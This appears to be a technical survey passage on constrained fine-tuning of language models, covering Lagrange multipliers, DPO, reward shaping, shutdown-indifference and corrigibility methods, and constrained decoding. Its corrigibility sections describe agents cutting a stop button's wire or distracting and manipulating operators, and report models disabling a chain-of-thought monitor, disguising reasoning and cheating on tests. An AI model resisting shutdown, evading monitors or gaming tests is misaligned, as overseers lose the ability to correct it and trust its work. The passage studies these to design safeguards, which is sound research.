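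*Safe RLHF* brought this scheme to language models in 2023. Its human annotators judged helpfulness and harmlessness separately, because a refusal can be both the safest answer and the least helpful. They labelled a response safe only if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories. One network learned a reward from the helpfulness comparisons, and another learned a cost from the harmlessness comparisons and the safety labels. Training alternated between improving the policy on reward minus $\lambda$ times cost and adjusting $\lambda$, which rose when the average cost was too high and fell otherwise. Human evaluators found Alpaca-7B, a small early chat model, more helpful and less harmful after three rounds of data collection and training.

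Alternating updates to the policy and the multiplier $\lambda$ tend to oscillate because $\lambda$ accumulates past violations. When the policy is unsafe, $\lambda$ keeps rising until the violation ends, and by then it can be higher than necessary. The policy then becomes overcautious, $\lambda$ drifts down, and the violations return.

A simple model shows how the policy and multiplier can fail to converge. Let $x$ be how far the policy's safety is above the requirement and $\ell$ how far the multiplier is above its correct value. Near the solution, each step raises $x$ in proportion to $\ell$ and lowers $\ell$ in proportion to $x$. With simultaneous updates and steps of size 0.1, the distance from the solution grows by 0.5% per step, so the pair spirals outward. With alternating updates, the pair circles the solution without converging. A divergence penalty damps this motion and can make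 the pair spiral inward, but the damping is weak when $\beta$ is small.

One remedy, borrowed from control engineering, is to make the multiplier respond to the current violation as well as to the accumulated total. Another is to add a penalty on the square of the violation, which is the augmented Lagrangian method. Both improve stability, and *Dual Optimistic Ascent (PI Control) is the Augmented Lagrangian Method in Disguise* (2025) shows that they are essentially the same method. *L3Ms* (Dhillon, Shi and colleagues, 2025) avoids a moving multiplier with a logarithmic barrier, a term that falls toward minus infinity as the model approaches the limit. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) uses a fixed penalty, which is a form of reward shaping.

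### Finding the multiplier before training

The alternation is unnecessary if the multiplier can be computed first. Huang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *One-Shot Safety Alignment for Large Language Models via Optimal Dualization*, point out that the formula for $\pi_r$ makes this possible. The best policy for the reward $r + \lambda g$ has an explicit formula, and so does the value it achieves:

$$D(\lambda) = \beta\,\mathbb{E}_x\left[\ln \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_0}\, e^{\left(r(x,y)+\lambda(g(x,y)-b)\right)/\beta}\right]$$

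This is the same convex function that gives the multiplier of any information projection, but with the reward included and an average over prompts $x$. The formula uses only responses from the reference model, so it can be evaluated without training.

The result assumes that some policy exceeds every safety requirement. The proof that the multipliers are unique and easy to find also assumes that the safety scores are bounded and that no constraint is redundant, meaning that no weighted combination of the safety scores is the same for every response to a prompt.

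Huang and colleagues work in two stages:

1. Sample responses from $\pi_0$, score each for reward and safety, and minimize $D$ to get $\lambda$.
2. Train the model once, without constraints, on the reward $r + \lambda g$.

The scored responses are reusable, so trying a stricter requirement or another $\beta$ in the first stage takes no new samples.

They also state the requirement as an improvement over the reference model instead of an absolute level. Human comparisons determine a score only up to a constant that can differ between prompts, so "an average safety score of at least 3" has no fixed meaning. Subtracting the reference model's score on the same prompts cancels these constants. *Safe RLHF* deals with this ambiguity by using the safety labels to place the boundary between safe and unsafe at zero.

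### Direct preference optimization

For the second stage, Huang and colleagues use direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023. DPO reads the formula for the optimum backwards. Solving it for the reward gives

$$r(y) = \beta\ln\frac{\pi_r(y)}{\pi_0(y)} + \beta\ln Z$$

Any policy that gives every response positive probability is therefore the optimum for some reward, and its probabilities determine that reward up to a constant. Nobody can compute the constant, because $Z$ is a sum over all responses, but modelling preferences doesn't require it. In the usual Bradley–Terry model, a person prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$ with probability $\sigma(r(y_1) - r(y_2))$, where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$, and the constant cancels in the difference.

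A trainer can therefore skip the reward network and adjust the policy itself until it makes the recorded preferences likely. For a preferred response $y^+$ and a rejected one $y^-$, the loss is

$$-\ln\sigma\left(\beta\ln\frac{\pi_\theta(y^+)}{\pi_0(y^+)} - \beta\ln\frac{\pi_\theta(y^-)}{\pi_0(y^-)}\right)$$

If $\beta = 0.1$ and the new policy triples the probability of $y^+$ and divides that of $y^-$ by three, the implied chance that a person prefers $y^+$ is 55%.

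DPO needs preferences that reflect $r + \lambda g$, but annotators judge helpfulness and safety separately. Huang and colleagues therefore score pairs of responses with $r + \lambda g$ and sample a winner from the Bradley–Terry model. When no scoring networks are available, they first train a helpful-only model and a safe-only model with DPO and compute the scores from those models' probabilities. This version did slightly worse, mainly because the probabilities predicted people's preferences imperfectly.

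### How well predicted safety matched trained safety

Huang and colleagues tested the method on Alpaca-7B with a single constraint. They sampled 128 responses to each of 1,000 prompts, calculated a multiplier for each of eight safety requirements, and trained a model with each multiplier. They measured safety relative to the starting model, in units of the safety network's score.

| $\lambda$ | Predicted change in safety | 95% interval for the trained model |
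|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | −1.42 | −1.48 to −0.90 |
| 0.35 | 0.09 | 0.02 to 0.67 |
| 0.50 | 1.20 | 1.24 to 1.91 |
| 0.75 | 2.82 | 2.49 to 3.07 |
| 0.90 | 3.47 | 3.61 to 4.14 |
| 1.13 | 4.24 | 3.89 to 4.38 |
| 1.25 | 4.54 | 4.10 to 4.67 |
| 2.00 | 5.39 | 5.00 to 5.39 |

Six of the eight predictions fall within the intervals, and in the other two cases the trained model was slightly safer than predicted. At the three strictest settings, the middle of the interval is 0.1 to 0.2 below the prediction, so the trained models probably fell a little short of it. This is still a good match for a multiplier chosen before any training. It is also much closer than Khalifa and colleagues achieved when they trained GPT-2 toward a projected distribution, although shifting an average score is easier than greatly changing the frequency of a rare feature.

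The first row also shows why the constraint is needed. With almost no weight on safety, training for helpfulness made the model less safe than before.

The same safety network supplied the scores for choosing $\lambda$, training the model and measuring the result. The table therefore tests how accurately the method reaches a target on that network's scale, and it would not reveal an error in the network. Huang and colleagues also had GPT-4 compare the responses, and at any given level of helpfulness their method was the safest of those they tested. Each model took about 15 hours to train on one GPU, while Huang and colleagues cite 20 hours on a faster GPU for an earlier method with a moving multiplier.

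### Work since 2024

*Enhancing LLM Safety via Constrained Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) had already combined DPO with a moving multiplier, but it retrained the model at every update. It also needed a reward network and a cost network. Du and colleagues need neither. They train one model on helpfulness comparisons with ordinary DPO, and its probabilities then stand in for the reward. To train the final model on safety comparisons, they solve the formula for the optimum of $r - \lambda c$ for the cost:

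$$c(y) = \frac{1}{\lambda}\left(r(y) - \beta\ln\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)} - \beta\ln Z\right)$$

Substituting this into the Bradley–Terry model gives a loss that depends only on the helpful model, the reference model and the policy being trained. The multiplier then rises or falls according to the measured cost of the new policy, and the process repeats.

Du and colleagues prove that after $K$ rounds, both the shortfall in the objective and the violation of the constraint are at most proportional to $1/\sqrt{K}$, plus errors from estimating costs and from gaps in the preference data. Quadrupling the number of rounds halves the $1/\sqrt{K}$ term. The guarantee applies to a policy drawn at random from the $K$ policies that training produced, because the policies can oscillate during training and any single one might be bad. A second version of the algorithm collects new comparisons where the data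 are sparse, so the bound no longer depends on the coverage of the original data.

The error terms in these guarantees grow with the square root of the number of possible prompt–response pairs, which makes the bounds useless for a real language model with, say, $10^{100}$ possible responses. The tested versions also differ from the analysed algorithm. One keeps $\lambda$ fixed at a value between 1 and 4, and both drop the limits on the policy that the proof requires.

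In experiments with Alpaca-7B, the fixed versions did better than all the other methods on TruthfulQA. On the *Safe RLHF* test set, the fixed versions with $\lambda$ of 2 or more did better than nearly all the other methods. They matched a variant of Wachi and colleagues' method and did worse than the final *Safe RLHF* model, which needs far more memory to train. The adaptive version started from the model with $\lambda = 2$ and trained for 20 more steps, which took under an hour. Its multiplier rose and then fell, as it should when a model starts out above the cost limit.

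Du and colleagues report that this adaptive phase considerably improved the model, but another of their results is hard to reconcile with this. At their chosen cost limit of 1.495, the adaptive version scored −3.0 for harmlessness and −10.0 for helpfulness, while the fixed version with $\lambda = 3$ scored 10.6 and 0.1 on the same test set with the same scoring networks. Raising the limit to 1.5 improved helpfulness by 5.7 points. The exact solution would change smoothly with the limit, so the jump suggests that 20 steps were too few for the multiplier to settle.

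Other papers apply moving multipliers outside safety. *ConstrainedSQL* (2025) uses one to train a model that turns questions into database queries. *AP-GRPO* (Zhang, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) trains models to reconstruct what patients with speech disorders said, and requires an average score of at least 0.95 for preserving clearly audible words. On recordings of patients with amyotrophic lateral sclerosis, one model's word error rate fell from 0.75 after supervised fine-tuning to 0.29, although the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the constraint.

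*AP-GRPO* departs from the projection because it divides the reward and the constraint score by their separate standard deviations within each group of samples before combining them. This makes the effective multiplier vary from prompt to prompt, whereas the projection for an average constraint uses the same multiplier on every prompt.

Other methods leave the model's weights unchanged and apply the constraint while generating text. *Bounded Rationality for LLMs* (2025) solves for the multipliers at that stage, and *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* trades off reward against cost during decoding.

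### What breaks the exact result

The projection identity holds for any set of policies, including the set a network can represent. But the argument that a multiplier gives the best compliant policy requires a convex set. A network's policies don't form one, because averaging two settings of the weights doesn't average the policies they produce.

Suppose a network can represent only two policies. One has an objective value of 1 and complies half the time, while the other has a value of 0 and always complies. The requirement is 90% compliance. The first policy is optimal for any multiplier below 2 and the second for any multiplier above 2, so an alternating method keeps switching between them. At $\lambda = 2$, $D$ reaches its minimum of 0.2, but the only compliant policy has a value of 0. This difference is the duality gap. Using the first policy for a random 20% of conversations would meet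 the requirement with an expected value of 0.2, which is why a guarantee for a randomly drawn policy is easier to prove than one for a single network.

Real networks are far more flexible. *ConstrainedSQL* gives a bound on the gap that depends mainly on how closely the network can approximate an arbitrary policy, and the gap disappears when the approximation is perfect. *Alignment of large language models with constrained learning* (2025), which extends Huang and colleagues' method to several rounds, finds that the error in the multiplier can grow with the square root of the approximation error. The square root of a small error is much larger than the error itself, so the multiplier can be noticeably wrong even when the objective is nearly right.

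Errors in the learned reward and safety networks matter more as the policy moves further from $\pi_0$. Huang and colleagues measure these errors on responses from $\pi_0$, but the trained policy gives more weight to other responses. In their bound, the error can grow by a factor of $\sqrt{\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[(\pi/\pi_0)^2]}$. For a filtered model this factor is $1/\sqrt{s}$, where $s$ is the starting compliance rate. It is 1.12 at 80% compliance and 100 at 0.01%, where the divergence is still only 9.2 nats. The bound also assumes that the true optimum satisfies the constraint as the learned network measures it, which Du and colleagues note is hard to verify.

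A batch of samples can also be too small. Huang and colleagues found that about 600 prompts were enough for a stable multiplier, but that fewer than about 100 responses per prompt gave multipliers that were too high, especially for strict requirements. This is probably because a reweighted batch cannot score higher than its best response, so each multiplier's effect is underestimated. The resulting model is safer than required and earns less reward than it could. If only one response in 10,000 complies, 99% of prompts will have no compliant response among 128 samples, and no multiplier can be estimated from those prompts.

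Some requirements can be met but not exceeded, such as 100% compliance with a yes/no rule. In that case the filtered model exists, but $D$ keeps falling as $\lambda$ grows and never reaches a minimum. A standard network cannot represent the filtered model either, because the network gives every response some probability. The multiplier also grows without limit if two requirements contradict each other. Du and colleagues cap it, at 10 in their experiments, which keeps training stable. However, a multiplier that stays at the cap may mean the model is still violating the constraint.

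Finally, the formula for $\pi_r$ assumes that the model controls everything that happens after the prompt. This is true of a single written response, because each token the model picks is added to the text, but not of an agent that browses websites or deals with customers, since their replies are partly random.

Suppose an agent can take a certain reward of 0.5 or a gamble that pays 1 or 0 with equal probability, and $\pi_0$ chooses each option half the time. Both options have the same average reward, so at any $\beta$ the best policy is $\pi_0$ itself. But if a developer applies the formula to complete histories, including the outcome of the gamble, then at $\beta = 0.1$ the tilted distribution gives the gamble a probability of 98.7%, and the agent nearly always wins it. No policy can produce that distribution, because the agent doesn't control the outcome.

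The correct calculation works backwards from the end of the task. It first averages over chance events, then uses the expected value of what follows to tilt only the probabilities of the agent's own choices. Multipliers still work, but reweighting complete histories once no longer gives the optimum. The agent's developer needs an estimate of future value at every step, and usually has to learn it.

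## Reward shaping and reward corrections

An agent that receives its only reward at the end of a long task gets little guidance along the way. Developers often add intermediate rewards, a practice called reward shaping, but the term covers three different operations. Potential-based shaping speeds up learning without changing which policy is best. A fixed penalty makes rule violations rarer but doesn't eliminate them. Step-by-step rewards can also add up to a total that encodes the rule itself, which makes the filtered model the best policy.

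### Potential-based shaping

Careless reward shaping can teach an agent unintended behaviour. In 1998, Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded an agent for riding a bicycle toward a goal but did not punish it for riding away. As Klassen (2016) recounts in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, the agent rode in circles 20 to 50 metres in radius around its starting point, earning reward on part of every lap.

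Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of shaping that prevents this. The developer chooses a function $\Phi$, the potential, which assigns a number to every state. Moving from state $s$ to state $s'$ then earns an extra reward of

$$F(s,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

where $\gamma$ is the discount factor, a number up to 1 that makes later rewards count for less. They proved that the same policies are optimal with the extra reward as without it. If $\gamma = 1$, riding in a circle earns nothing, because the agent loses on the way back what it gained on the way out.

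For a task that ends after $N$ steps, the proof is a sum in which nearly everything cancels:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{N-1}\gamma^t\big[\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\big] = \gamma^N\Phi(s_N) - \Phi(s_0)$$

The agent's actions do not change the starting potential $\Phi(s_0)$, so it cannot affect the agent's choices. The final potential can, as Grześ (2017) pointed out in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*. In one of his examples, an agent can end in a state worth 0, with a potential of 1,000, or a state worth 100, with a potential of 10. For any $\gamma$ above about 0.1, shaping gives the first state the higher return. Setting the final potential to zero solves the problem.

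*HarnessMDP* (2026) applies the theorem to software that controls language-model agents. With $\gamma = 1$ and a final potential of zero, shaping lowers the objective by the same constant for every policy. This still holds with a KL penalty, so the unconstrained optimum $\pi_r$ does not change.

Potential-based shaping can speed up learning. Ng and colleagues tested it on a grid where an attempted move succeeded with probability 0.8 and otherwise went in a random direction. Their potential was minus the distance to the goal divided by 0.8, a rough estimate of the reward still to come, and it helped the agent learn faster. Wiewiora proves in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that, for several common algorithms, shaping has the same effect on learning as starting the agent's value estimates at $\Phi$. A better starting estimate speeds up learning but doesn't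 change which policy is optimal, so potential-based shaping cannot impose an invariant. If the shop's assistant gives out discount codes in 47% of responses at its optimum, it will still do so after shaping with any potential that ends at zero.

Ng and colleagues also proved a converse. Any other kind of added reward can change the optimal policy in some environment, and *Calculus on MDPs* (2022) shows that this remains true for a much smaller set of environments than they considered. For text generation with a KL penalty, the converse is easy to check. The optimum depends on the total reward of each response, up to a constant for each prompt. An added reward leaves the optimum unchanged only if its total is the same for every response, and any such reward is potential-based. (Take $\Phi$ to be the added reward so far minus that total.)

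Many shaping rewards in current use don't meet this condition. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) studies rewards that a language model writes for other agents, and warns that a bonus on every step can let an agent collect more reward by delaying completion. *Length Value Model* (2026) suggests using a learned predictor of response length as the potential, but cautions that the standard guarantee doesn't directly apply if the predictor changes while the policy trains. Grześ is less concerned about changing potentials, citing earlier work that allows them under mild conditions.

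### A fixed penalty for violations

Suppose training subtracts a penalty $c$ from the reward of every response that breaks a rule. This changes the total reward and therefore the optimal policy. With a KL penalty of weight $\beta$, the optimal policy is the usual exponential tilt, so subtracting $c$ multiplies the odds of a violation by $e^{-c/\beta}$, which makes violations less likely but never eliminates them.

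To reduce the violation rate of the shop's assistant from 20% to 1%, the penalty must lower the odds of a violation from 1/4 to 1/99, a factor of 24.75. This requires a penalty of $\beta\ln 24.75$, or about $3.2\beta$, which is 0.32 at $\beta = 0.1$.

The calculation assumes that the task reward doesn't favour violations. The first row of the table below has no task reward. The other rows use the earlier customer ratings, with a reward of 0.1 for response A, 0 for response B and the amount shown for a code.

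| Reward for a code | Violations without a penalty | Violations with a penalty of 0.32 | Penalty needed for 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| No task reward | 20% | 1% | 0.32 |
| 0.2 | 47% | 3.5% | 0.45 |
| 0.5 | 95% | 42% | 0.75 |

An adaptive multiplier, which *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes as a learned penalty for violation, would reach the figures in the last column during training. A fixed penalty cannot adjust when customers start to value codes more, but it does not oscillate.

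With a hinge, the exact choice of $c$ matters less. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* estimates the average cost over a batch and penalizes only the part above a threshold. In the ideal case, $c$ then only has to be at least as large as the correct multiplier. With a threshold of 1% violations, a hinged penalty of 0.75 would keep violations at 1% in all three rows, whereas an ordinary penalty of 0.75 would push them well below 1% in the first two. A hinged penalty that is too small works no better than an ordinary one of the same size, so the developer needs an upper bound on how strongly the task will reward violations.

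### Rewards that add up to the rule

Shaping can also impose a rule exactly. In Grześ's formula, the final potential changes the optimum, so a developer can choose a final potential that produces the optimum they want.

Let $h$ be the probability that the reference model, continuing from the text so far, finishes with a response that obeys the rule. Before the first token, $h$ is the starting compliance rate $s$. When the response is finished, $h$ is 1 if it obeys the rule and 0 if it doesn't. With $\gamma = 1$ and the potential $\Phi = \beta\ln h$, each token earns

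$$\beta\ln\frac{h(\text{text including the token})}{h(\text{text before it})}$$

Over a whole response $y$, these rewards add up to $\beta\ln h(y) - \beta\ln s$. Inserting this total into the formula for the best policy gives

$$\pi_0(y)\,e^{\ln h(y) - \ln s} = \frac{\pi_0(y)\,h(y)}{s}$$

This is the filtered model. If there is a task reward as well, the optimum is $\pi_r$ conditioned on obeying the rule.

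For example, suppose that responses A and C both open with "Thanks for asking". A has probability 0.50 and the two together have probability 0.65, so $h$ is 0.769 after this opening. The reward for the opening is $-0.039\beta$, because it makes a code slightly more likely. Finishing with A adds $0.262\beta$, for a total of $0.223\beta$, while finishing with C gives a reward of minus infinity. Response B has a different opening but the same total as A, so the rule leaves the odds between A and B unchanged.

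The intermediate values of $\Phi$ affect only how quickly the model learns, so a rough estimate of $h$ gives the same optimum as long as its final values are right. An exact $h$ also gives the filtered model's next-token probabilities without any training. The infinite penalty is a practical problem because training software needs finite numbers, but replacing minus infinity with $-c$ in the final potential turns the method back into a fixed penalty.

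*Beyond Imitation* (2025) uses the same cancellation in the other direction. Under its assumptions, the log-probability that a fine-tuned model gives a token equals the task reward plus a difference in potential, so the log-probabilities can serve as token-by-token rewards for further training.

### Making an agent indifferent to shutdown

Other reward corrections aim to remove an agent's motive to influence an event, such as a shutdown or a change of its goals. They matter because most goals are easier to achieve if the agent keeps running. In *Utility indifference*, Armstrong (2010) imagined guarding a powerful AI with explosives and someone ready to detonate them. The AI would have a reason to seize the detonator unless it valued being blown up exactly as much as continuing to run.

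Armstrong's correction produces this indifference without requiring anyone to understand the AI's utility function $u$. Let $X$ be an event that may or may not happen. Take all the possible worlds that share the same history up to that point, and let $U_1$ be their average utility if $X$ happens and $U_0$ their average utility if it doesn't. In the worlds where $X$ happens, the corrected utility is

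$$v = u - U_1 + U_0$$

On average, the AI now does equally well whether or not $X$ happens. Armstrong proves that the probability of $X$ doesn't affect the AI's decisions before $X$. The theorem works best for an event whose probability the AI cannot change, such as a quantum measurement. If the AI became certain in advance that $X$ would happen, computing $U_0$ would require dividing zero by zero. In *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards* (2017), Armstrong and O'Rourke extended the idea to agents that act as if an event could never happen, and to agents that switch from one reward to another as if they hadn't anticipated the change.

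A small decision tree shows where such corrections succeed and fail. An agent has a job worth 10 units of reward. While it works, there is a 50% chance that its operator presses a stop button, in which case it earns nothing. Before starting, the agent has three options:

- It can leave the button alone.
- It can cut the button's wire, so that a request to stop has no effect.
- It can distract the operator, who then never makes a request.

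Suppose either kind of interference reduces the agent's reward by 1. Leaving the button alone then yields 5 on average and interfering yields 9, so the agent interferes. Utility indifference gives the agent a reward of 10 if the operator stops it, the same as it would otherwise have earned. Leaving the button alone now yields 10, so the agent has no reason to give up 1 by interfering.

*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) showed that this result is fragile. If the agent can make a small gain of 1 by putting the button's hardware to another use, interfering is worth 11, and the agent interferes despite the compensation. A large reward for shutting down is no better, because an agent with perfectly good goals would then shut itself down too. Carey also considered continually adjusting the compensation to keep the agent indifferent, but then its choice is often undefined. If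 the agent deferred to the operator whenever it was indifferent, it would defer every time shutdown was possible, which would defeat the purpose of giving it autonomy.

When all the options are worth the same, a KL penalty keeps the reference model's probabilities unchanged. If the reference model interferes in 10% of runs, the trained agent does too. With $\beta = 1$ and utility indifference in place, a cost of 1 for interfering lowers this to 3.9%, and a gain of 1 raises it to 23%. Without the correction, the same gain would raise it to 98%. Utility indifference therefore removes most of the pressure to interfere, but a small incentive can still more than double the rate.

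### Causal indifference

Utility indifference has another weakness, which Carey and Everitt (2023) analyse in *Human Control*. The agent plans as if no request to stop could arrive, so it has no reason to keep the stop button working. Causal indifference, which they credit to Taylor, makes the agent prepare for both possibilities. It chooses the policy that maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}[R_N \mid \mathrm{do}(\text{no request})] + \mathbb{E}[R_S \mid \mathrm{do}(\text{request})]$$

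Here $R_N$ is the normal reward, and $R_S$ is $-k$ if the agent keeps running after a request and 0 if it stops. The "do" means an outside intervention fixes whether a request arrives, so the agent gains no reward by making a request less likely.

In the decision tree, cutting the wire now carries a penalty of $k$, because the agent would keep running after the imagined request. If $k$ is large, the agent leaves the wire alone even when cutting it would bring a gain. Distracting the operator carries no penalty, because in the imagined case the request arrives anyway and the agent obeys it. The agent therefore still distracts the operator if doing so brings a gain.

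Carey and Everitt give an example of the same flaw. Half the time, a person wants the system to shut down. The system earns extra reward by manipulating the person, who may then fail to request shutdown. Under both indifference methods, the system chooses to manipulate. This gives the person an expected utility of −1/4, whereas shutting down would have given 0.

Their positive results assume "vigilance", meaning that the person requests shutdown whenever continuing would do more harm than stopping. Given vigilance, the result for causal indifference holds if some obedient policy exists and stopping is harmless under the policy the method chooses. Utility indifference requires more, including that the agent's preferred first action always leaves shutdown possible.

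### The corrigibility transformation

An agent is corrigible if its goal gives it no incentive to avoid changes that people make through approved channels. Hudson (2026), in *Corrigibility Transformation*, describes a way to convert almost any goal into a corrigible one:

1. Let the agent choose, with every action, whether to accept or refuse changes sent through those channels. Refusing costs nothing.
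2. For each action, predict the total future reward under the original goal if the agent takes that action and refuses changes.
3. Pay the agent this predicted amount as soon as it selects the action, whether it accepts or refuses, and add a small bonus $\delta$ for accepting.
4. Set the discount factor to zero, so that the agent cares only about the immediate payment.

An agent with the original goal would never give up reward to cut a wire, because it can refuse to stop without losing any. In the decision tree where interfering reduces the reward by 1, leaving the button alone and refusing to stop is worth 10, and interfering is worth 9. Under the new goal, leaving the button alone and accepting the stop is worth 10 plus the bonus, so it becomes the best choice.

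Hudson proves that the new goal is corrigible whenever the original is "basic", meaning that its reward doesn't depend on what goal the agent has. The new goal also leaves the agent's expected reward under the original goal unchanged until the first request for a change. This second result also requires that an action has the same effects on the world whichever goal the agent holds. The condition would fail if, for instance, people cooperated more with agents they could correct. Hudson expects that such failures would usually favour the corrigible agent.

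The theorem doesn't rule out interference that is free or profitable, so Hudson recommends making it at least slightly costly to disrupt the channels. If interfering brings a gain of 1, the scores in the decision tree are as follows:

| | Leaves the button alone | Cuts the wire | Distracts the operator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original reward | 5 | 11 | 11 |
| Utility indifference | 10 | 11 | 11 |
| Causal indifference | 10 | 11 − $k$ | 11 |
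| Corrigibility transformation, accepting changes | 10 + $\delta$ | 11 + $\delta$ | 11 + $\delta$ |

The transformed agent still interferes, and it still counts as corrigible because it acts for the extra unit of reward and would do the same if nobody could ever change its goal.

Hudson tested the method on a grid where an agent had to cross a tile that requested shutdown 90% of the time. The transformed agent accepted shutdown in 92% of 64 training runs and never pressed the button that disabled the tile. An ordinary agent accepted in 8%. An agent that had no ability to refuse pressed the disabling button in 80% of runs. A fourth agent's reward was 128 for accepting shutdown and 32 for reaching the goal, yet it accepted in only 9%. Its best policy was to accept, so the failure was due more to training than to the reward. All the agents had first trained on examples of refusing shutdown,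 and the fourth apparently never unlearned this.

### Incentives and output probabilities

Indifference methods and the corrigibility transformation hold an incentive fixed and let the agent's behaviour follow from its other incentives. An information projection fixes the probabilities of the behaviour directly. If the rule forbids interfering with the shutdown button, the filtered model interferes 0% of the time, however much reward interference would bring. However, whoever writes the rule must be able to recognize interference. Hudson argues for working on incentives on the grounds that nobody can list every way to block a shutdown request.

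Another of Hudson's experiments shows how much the two approaches can differ. Three language models had to write code that would pass a set of tests, and they could pass only by cheating. The prompt warned that a monitor would read their reasoning and shut them down if it detected an intention to cheat. When the stated goal was to pass the tests and the models knew they could disable the monitor, they disabled it 73% of the time. When the prompt described the transformed goal instead, this fell to 1%, and attempts to disguise their reasoning fell from 17% to 0.1%. The models still cheated 92% of the time. A projection onto responses that never cheat would have removed the cheating but left the relative probabilities of the remaining responses unchanged, including those that disable the monitor. The experiment changed only the prompt, so it doesn't show what training on the transformed goal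 would do.

A projection can make an agent more likely to avoid shutdown. Suppose an agent distracts its operator half the time. The other half of the time, the operator always asks it to stop, and it obeys half of those requests. The rule requires the agent to obey every request. Filtering whole histories removes the quarter in which it disobeys, so the agent then distracts its operator two-thirds of the time. This is the Judy Benjamin effect again, since filtering changes the rate of requests, which the rule does not constrain. Correcting only the agent's response to a request keeps distraction at 50% but raises the divergence from 0.288 to 0.347 nats.

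Carey and Everitt propose maximizing reward subject to constraints on behaviour. The agent must be certain to stop if a request arrives, even a request that its actions would normally prevent. It must also ensure that the person is vigilant, and that stopping it never leaves the person worse off on average than a neutral baseline. These constraints rule out cutting the wire and any distraction that keeps the person from making a needed request. But vigilance and harm depend on the person's true utility function, and Carey and Everitt concede that a developer who knew that function could simply train the agent to maximize it.

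## Turning the projected distribution into a text generator

The formula for a projected distribution applies only to finished responses, but a language model needs a probability for every possible next token. An opening such as "Thanks for asking" can change the chance that a discount code will follow, even though it contains nothing for a checker to reject. Sampling from the projection one token at a time requires estimating that chance at every step.

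### The exact next-token correction

The correction uses $h$ from the reward-shaping example, the chance that $\pi_0$ will complete the text so far in a way that obeys the rule. At any point in the text, $\pi_0$ picks token $v$ and then goes on to comply with probability $\pi_0(v)$ times the value of $h$ after $v$. It complies by any route with probability $h$ before $v$. Among compliant continuations, the share that begin with $v$ is therefore

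$$p^*(v \mid \text{text}) = \pi_0(v \mid \text{text})\,\frac{h(\text{text} + v)}{h(\text{text})}$$

This is the filtered model's exact next-token probability. *Attention Meets Reachability* (Alpay and Senturk, 2026) gives the same short proof from Bayes' rule and identifies the result as a Doob h-transform, a standard tool in probability theory.

Suppose a reply opens with "Sorry" or "Sure", each with probability 0.5, and $\pi_0$ then obeys the rule 90% of the time after "Sorry" and 10% of the time after "Sure". Before the first token, $h$ is 0.5, so the correction multiplies the probability of "Sorry" by 1.8 and that of "Sure" by 0.2. The filtered model therefore opens with "Sorry" 90% of the time.

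A rate constraint needs the same correction, with $h$ replaced by the average of $e^{\lambda\phi}$ over completions. For a yes/no rule, this average is $1 + (e^\lambda - 1)h$. In the example, raising compliance from 50% to 90% requires $e^\lambda = 9$, so the average is 8.2 after "Sorry" and 1.8 after "Sure". The projected model therefore opens with "Sorry" 82% of the time.

### How masking distorts the distribution

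Most software that makes a model write valid JSON or database queries uses a simpler method, masking. At each step, it sets a token's probability to zero if no compliant response could follow, and rescales the other tokens' probabilities to sum to one. Nie, Meng and colleagues (2026) point out in *Future Validity is the Missing Statistic* that this amounts to setting $h$ to 1 for every permitted token. Every response that finishes complies, but the responses' probabilities match the projected distribution only if $h$ is the same for all permitted tokens at each step.

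In the example, both openings can still lead to a compliant reply, so masking leaves them at 50/50. Suppose the second token settles whether the reply complies. After "Sure", masking removes 90% of the probability and scales up the remaining tenth. The divergence from $\pi_0$ is

$$0.5\ln\tfrac{1}{0.9} + 0.5\ln\tfrac{1}{0.1} \approx 1.20 \text{ nats}$$

The filtered model's divergence is only $\ln 2$, or 0.69 nats. By the Pythagorean identity, the remaining 0.51 nats of the masked model's divergence is its divergence from the filtered model.

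*The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs* (2026) describes masking as a KL projection repeated at every token. Each of these projections makes the smallest possible change to one next-token distribution, but together they do not make the smallest change to the distribution over whole responses. If $\alpha_t$ is the total probability that $\pi_0$ gives to the permitted tokens at step $t$, masking gives a compliant response the probability

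$$\frac{\pi_0(y)}{\alpha_1\alpha_2\cdots\alpha_T}$$

The filtered model divides the probability of every compliant response by the same number, $s$. Masking divides it by a number that depends on the response, and responses that pass through the most heavily masked steps are boosted the most. Masking makes compliant replies that open with "Sure" 10 times as likely and those that open with "Sorry" 1.11 times as likely, whereas the filtered model makes both twice as likely.

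*The Parser Already Knows* (Özgü, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives a more lopsided case. A model writes five random binary digits, and the rule allows only 00000 and strings that start with 1. Each of the 17 allowed strings should have probability 1/17. Masking gives 00000 a probability of 1/2, because once the first digit is 0, the mask forces the other four to be 0.

The same thing happens with ordinary prose. *Guaranteed Generation from Large Language Models* (Kim, Thonet and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a ban on the word "malaria". The filtered model would write fewer sentences that begin "This proliferation of mosquitoes raises the risk of", whereas a masked model writes them as often as before and ends them with another word. Similarly, if the shop masked its discount codes, customers would still read "Your code is", followed by something other than a code.

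Nie and colleagues measured the distortion by total variation distance, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that don't overlap. When Qwen3-8B wrote strings of balanced brackets, the distance between the masked and filtered distributions was 0.996. This case is extreme because the model produced a valid string only about once in ten million attempts without a mask. The distance ranged from 0.17 to 0.68 for small JSON formats with 3 to 24 valid outputs, and was small for some permissive patterns. In a toy model of the bracket task, masked strings averaged 5.85 characters, compared with 2.77 under exact conditioning.

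Speculative decoding is a common way to speed up generation, in which a small model drafts tokens and the large one checks them. Nie and colleagues also prove that it reproduces the masked distribution without correcting its distortion. The distortion may not matter for a program that needs one valid database query, as long as the query is right, but it matters a great deal to a developer who wants everything except the forbidden behaviour to stay as it was.

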